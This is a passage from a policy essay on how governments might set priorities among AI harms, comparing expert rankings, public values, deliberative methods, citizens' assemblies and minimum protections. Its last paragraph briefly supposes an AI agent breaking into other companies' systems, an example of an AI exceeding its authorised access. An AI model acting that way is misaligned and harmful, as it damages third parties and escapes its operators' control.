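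Heinzerling's criticism weakens the claim about environmental rules more than the general idea, because over half of the potential gains in the study came from medicine and less than 2% came from reallocating money within the EPA. *The Humbugs of the Anti-Regulatory Movement* (Heinzerling and Ackerman, 2002) also disputes the wider evidence that regulators are obtuse or stubborn. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, Graham defends cost-benefit analysis from his experience reviewing federal rules at the White House from 2001 to 2006. He argues that it helped protect valuable life-saving rules under a pro-business administration.

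For AI, the case for insulation is strongest where the work needs rare skills or secret information, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. It is weaker for setting priorities across all harms. The Delphi panel and the London survey's researchers would probably produce very different lists, so whoever appointed the specialists would decide much of the ranking. There are also no annual figures for deaths from AI catastrophes to show which specialists are right.

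Sunstein also opposes pure rule by experts. He accepts that some deaths are worse than others and that a regulatory system needs public confidence to work. He advises officials to respond to "people's values, not to their errors", but it is difficult for them to tell the two apart.

Even the EPA's own evidence is less clear than it looks. Sunstein reports that the public's top health worries included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, polluted waterways and hazardous waste sites, and that the agency's experts rated none of them "high". But the experts hadn't ranked the two nuclear risks at all, so the lack of a "high" rating doesn't show that they considered those risks low.

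### The case against expert priorities

At Breyer's confirmation hearing, Senator Joseph Biden called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that Americans would change their values if they saw a cost-benefit analysis. Scholars have developed this complaint in several ways.

Paul Slovic argues that ordinary people have a "rival rationality". They consider things that a death toll omits, such as dread and lack of control. Sunstein replies that people in the same research made large factual mistakes about which dangers kill most often. Both can be true, since someone may have a good reason to dread a hazard and still overestimate how many people it kills.

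The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette focuses on decisions made with incomplete evidence. An expert can wrongly condemn a harmless technology, which mostly hurts its producers, or wrongly approve a harmful one, which mostly hurts the people exposed to it. Scientists usually demand strong evidence before they announce an effect, which makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely. Shrader-Frechette argues that this convention makes sense in a laboratory but is an ethical choice in regulation, and that the people exposed should have a say in it. If a bias test of an AI hiring tool were inconclusive, for example, an employer could easily worry more about rejecting a fair tool, and its staff about keeping a biased one.

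Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, argue that many of the fears Sunstein calls irrational express people's ideas of a good society, so expert cost-benefit analysis detaches the law from those ideas. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, add that a commitment to democracy forbids officials from simply dismissing such fears as failures of reasoning. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answers that cultural outlooks affect beliefs about risk through the same limits on human reasoning, partly because people are influenced by those around them.

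This is a serious objection, because a belief can express someone's values and still be false, and a ban based on it would waste money without making anyone safer. Kahan and colleagues also concede that Sunstein's reliance on technical analysis may protect the law from a divisive contest in which each group uses regulation to endorse its own vision of society. This protection matters more for AI now that American liberals and conservatives disagree more about the risk of extinction.

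Christiansen and Hallsson compare these two theories of public fear and argue that governments need to know why citizens disagree with experts before deciding how to make policy. Their typical case is a technology that citizens want to restrict and scientists consider safe. With AI, some specialists are more alarmed than the public about catastrophe and less alarmed about jobs, so a government that deferred to experts could end up with stricter rules on catastrophic risks and looser rules on harms to jobs.

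### Experts on facts, citizens on values

One compromise is to let experts estimate the harms and let citizens or their representatives decide how much each harm matters. In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended something similar, advising agencies to keep scientific assessment distinct from policy choices. A 1996 report by the council recommended that affected people help frame the assessment from the start, because early choices about what to measure can determine the outcome.

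The Delphi panel's severity scale is a good test of how cleanly the two jobs separate. Its thresholds for catastrophe implied a value of $100,000 per death, whereas US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, the financial threshold would have been $10 trillion. Far fewer cyberattacks would have qualified, and the experts' estimates for weapons and cyberattacks would surely have fallen, even though their beliefs about cyberattacks would have stayed the same.

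An estimate such as "a 21% chance of catastrophe" is a factual claim only once someone has defined catastrophe. Citizens could choose the definition before the experts begin. Experts could also report deaths, money, lost jobs and wrongful decisions separately, as the EPA did with its four kinds of risk, and let someone else convert them to a common scale. Some value choices would remain, such as how much evidence a harm needs before it is listed, but they would be easier to see.

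The compromise also underestimates citizens, who often know facts that experts don't.

### What the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew

After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. In June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst-affected areas. It expected to lift the ban within about three weeks, but the last restrictions in Britain did not end until 2012.

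The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and examined what had gone wrong. The scientists' forecast relied on studies of clay soils, which trap caesium. Acidic, peaty hill soils leave it available to plants, so the sheep kept eating contaminated grass.

The experts also made mistakes about farming. In one trial, they spread a mineral on the ground to see if it would absorb the caesium, and kept sheep in fenced plots to compare the results. Farmers warned that hill sheep don't thrive when fenced in, and the researchers later abandoned the trial. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, which the farmers knew would use up grass that the flock needed later in the year.

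The scientists needed the farmers' knowledge of sheep and hill farms to design a sensible trial, even though the farmers weren't experts on radiation and couldn't have predicted how long the caesium would last. Likewise, call-centre staff might notice that a monitoring system counts helping a confused customer as wasted time. A government that asked them only about their values would miss this evidence about the size of a harm, though the evidence would be of very little use in assessing biological weapons.

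### People who can't file comments

No consultation of affected groups can include people who aren't born yet. Advocates for future generations argue that even a fair consultation of everyone alive today would miss most of the people a lasting catastrophe would affect, and that expert priorities partly correct for this.

The choice of discount rate shows how much is at stake. Economists often give future costs less weight for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a million deaths in 100 years count as

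1,000,000 / 1.03¹⁰⁰ ≈ 52,000

deaths today. With no discount, they count as a million. The EPA's experts ran into this question in 1987, and the committee that reviewed their work objected to discounting the future value of natural resources. There are reasonable arguments for discounting money, because people can invest it, but it is much harder to explain why a death matters less because of its date.

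Someone concerned about future people might still rank another harm above extinction, because future people could also inherit permanent inequality or die of diseases that a delayed technology would have cured.

Some governments have tried to give future people a representative. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review their work but can't overrule them. In Yahaba, Japan, organisers asked some residents to discuss the town's plans as if they lived in 2060. Those groups paid more attention to slow, difficult problems than groups who spoke as themselves. Role-play is an easy way to keep participants from forgetting future people, though it can't reveal what those people will want.

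### How much officials need to agree on

Officials often don't need to fully settle a dispute about values. In the earlier example of three harms, A threatened many people but had a low probability, B was certain to injure 6,000 people in the poorest tenth of the population, and C fell in between. If an injury to someone in the poorest tenth counts w times as much as any other injury, the scores are 9,000 + 1,000w for A, 6,000w for B and 4,000 + 4,000w for C.

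Setting each pair equal gives the weights at which the order changes. C passes A when 5,000 = 3,000w, which gives w of about 1.67. B passes A at w = 1.8 and passes C at w = 2.

| Weight w | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 1.67 | A, C, B |
| 1.67 to 1.8 | C, A, B |
| 1.8 to 2 | C, B, A |
| Above 2 | B, C, A |

An official who would use a weight of 2.5 and one who would use 10 have very different views of justice, but they agree on the order. The group only needs to decide whether w is below 1.67 or above 2. It needs to be more precise only if its members want a weight in between.

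The same method works for disputed facts. If every injury counts equally, C scores 8,000 and B scores 6,000. Harm A would injure a million people, so it ranks first if its probability is above 0.8% and last if it is below 0.6%. Experts who disagree over whether the probability is 1% or 5% don't need to settle the question for this ranking, because A comes first either way.

Governments may need even less agreement to decide what to spend on first. One budget would prevent 5% of A, half of B or 20% of C. Multiplying the scores by these shares gives 450 + 50w for A, 3,000w for B and 800 + 800w for C. B comes first whenever w is above 0.36, so everyone who counts poor people's injuries at least as heavily as other people's would spend the money on B. Even if the estimate for B is much too high, B would stay first with equal weights as long as the budget prevented more than about 27% of it.

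Officials would therefore be wise to estimate what the remedies cost before they argue about values. A real list will be more complicated. The 24 risks in the Delphi study, for example, form 276 pairs, each with its own break-even point, and more than one weight would be in dispute. But a government that can fund ten programmes only has to consider the pairs near the cut-off.

### Ranking by deliberation

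Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed a more careful way for groups to rank risks. It works roughly like this:

1. Organisers draw up a list of risks that overlap as little as possible.
2. They choose the attributes that matter, such as expected deaths, injuries, uncertainty and people's control over the risk.
3. They write a short summary of each risk, using the same attributes every time.
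4. Each participant ranks the risks, then separately says how important each attribute is. Organisers calculate a second ranking from those answers, and the participant compares the two.
5. Small groups discuss the risks and agree on a ranking, after which each person can revise their own.
6. Organisers publish the results along with the remaining disagreements.

The fourth step is particularly useful. Someone who says that deaths matter most but ranks a non-fatal risk first has either made a mistake or cares about something missing from the list of attributes. The Delphi experts who ranked overreliance high for concern but low for severity might have used this step to find out which was true of them.

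In one test, 218 risk managers ranked the health and safety risks at a fictional middle school. Their direct rankings agreed reasonably well with the calculated ones, and most participants were satisfied with the process. They also tended to produce similar rankings even when they disagreed about how much each attribute mattered, as did the two officials with weights of 2.5 and 10.

But these were professionals, and they had nothing at stake because the school was imaginary. The method also needs decent estimates for the summaries. For AI catastrophes, an honest summary would give a range so wide that participants might pick the end that suits them.

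### Scores and weights

Multi-criteria analysis turns the same idea into a single number. Experts score each harm on each criterion, usually from 0 to 100, and someone assigns the weights. The total is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a score, each w is a weight and the weights add up to 1.

In 2010 a British committee led by David Nutt scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria of harm. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful, with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54, largely because of the harm drinkers do to other people. Heroin, crack and methamphetamine scored worse on harm to users alone. Critics pointed out that alcohol is legal and widely used, so its score doesn't show how dangerous heroin would be if shops sold it. British drug law didn't follow the ranking. The government had already dismissed Nutt as its chief drugs adviser in 2009, after he publicly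 criticised its policy.

The weights are also easy to misuse. Each weight should reflect how much the best and worst options on the list differ on that subject, not how important the subject sounds. If every AI policy under consideration would cost between $1 million and $2 million, even people who care a lot about public money should give cost a small weight.

A single total can also hide who suffers. A policy could score well by reducing small annoyances for millions of people while ruining the lives of a few thousand others. If a government uses this method for AI, it should publish the separate scores and let people change the weights.

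### Citizens' assemblies and AI stand-ins

A citizens' assembly brings together perhaps 50 to 150 people to study a question over several weekends. Organisers send invitations by lottery, then select from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Specialists and campaigners brief the members, who discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations.

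An assembly of 99 citizens helped Ireland resolve its long dispute over abortion. It recommended a more liberal law, and 66% of voters agreed to change the constitution in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI, but their advice was not binding.

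Random selection can leave small affected groups with few or no members in an assembly. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random assembly of 100 will include two of its members on average, and has a 13% chance of including none. The organisers can reserve extra places for the group, or ask it to hold its own assembly first and present the results.

Assemblies are also slow and expensive, and AI moves quickly. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested a possible shortcut, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues on their behalf (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). They first asked agents for simulated people to write an open-ended policy. The agents agreed almost immediately, because a vague statement can satisfy everyone, so the researchers then made them divide a fixed budget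 among four priorities. For privacy, for example, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data and personal ownership of data.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting such budgets. On average, they rated their satisfaction 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when they sent an agent in their place, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget. They also changed their own preferred budgets slightly more when they took part directly.

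These scores are encouraging but give little evidence of whether the budgets were good. No participant debated with another human, and each budget covered one topic, so nobody had to weigh privacy against biological weapons. The agents' influence also depended on how they behaved, which a well-funded lobby could exploit. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less pulled the final budget towards their person's preferences. Speaking later had the same effect.

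Anthis and colleagues measure influence in a way that governments could borrow. The similarity between a person's budget b and the group's budget g is

100 − ½ Σ|bᵢ − gᵢ|

Suppose a welfare claimant wants to divide the money 50, 30, 15 and 5, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20. The differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80. An official could calculate this for every participant to check whether final budgets were consistently closer to some groups' wishes than to others'.

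### Reserved budgets and minimum protections

A government can also avoid comparing very different harms by dividing the money first. It might reserve 30% of its AI budget for catastrophic risks, 30% for workers and 20% for discrimination and privacy, and leave the rest open to projects on any harm. In July 2025, for example, the UK AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund solely for alignment research, so those projects don't compete with job training.

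Reserving money guarantees some funding for addressing harms that would otherwise lose every comparison, but it can be wasteful. In the three-harm example, spending the whole budget on B would prevent 3,000 injuries. Splitting it equally among the three harms would prevent only about 1,700, assuming results are proportional to spending.

The result changes if the first money spent on a problem does the most good, as Morgenstern suspected of neglected environmental risks. Suppose spending half the budget on a problem achieves 80% of the effect of spending all of it. Splitting the budget equally between B and C would then prevent 2,400 + 1,280 = 3,680 injuries, more than spending it all on B. The first money spent on neglected AI harms may also do the most good.

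A reservation is less secure when the rule behind it is easy to revoke. In 2021 President Biden ordered that 40% of the benefits of certain climate and energy spending should go to disadvantaged communities. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Minimum protections work differently, because no total can outweigh them. The EU's ban on social scoring still applies even if a company shows that its system would save money. Such limits suit harms that a majority might be tempted to impose on a minority. They also reassure affected groups that they will keep some protection even if experts rank their concerns low.

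Absolute rules ignore the size of a risk. A 1958 US law banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. As laboratories learned to detect ever smaller traces, the rule threatened pesticides that regulators considered practically harmless, and in 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues. The rest of the rule still applies. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to ban the dye Red No. 3 from food, although the dye causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that doesn't occur in humans.

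Britain's safety regulator sets a limit on risk and weighs costs below it. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the benefit. Below those limits, employers must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. A similar rule for AI would need to specify whether the limit applied to one model, one company or the whole industry, because twenty companies could each stay just below the limit while their combined risk was many times higher.

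Legislators can weaken minimum protections as well, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk rules.

### Which remedy fits which disagreement

The best procedure depends on why the rankings differ.

| Cause of the gap | Remedy | An AI example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side isn't thinking of a harm, or hasn't seen existing evidence | Inform | Give unions and safety researchers the same summaries of job losses and cyberattacks | The evidence doesn't exist, or people distrust whoever supplies it |
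| Nobody knows the size of the harm | Investigate | Repeat the laboratory trial of AI help with biology, using current models | Only a disaster could settle the question |
| A group ranks what it has the power to change | Change mandates | Let a regulator examine how quickly employers replace staff | The new powers come without money or staff |
| People accept the same figures but weigh them differently | Vote | Ask legislators how much more harm to the poorest should count | A majority can impose its losses on a minority |

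Most real disputes will have several causes. It usually makes sense to address gaps in information first, because this takes few resources and may resolve some of the disagreement. Officials can then look for break-even points, pay for research only where a plausible answer would change the order, and put the remaining value choices to a vote. Minimum protections need to be in place before that vote, or the losing side will have no reason to accept the result.

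This sequence is too slow for emergencies. When an AI agent is breaking into other companies' systems, a regulator has to act on expert advice within hours and justify the decision to the public later. Slower harms leave more time, but a vote to put job losses first would achieve little while no regulator has a mandate to deal with them.
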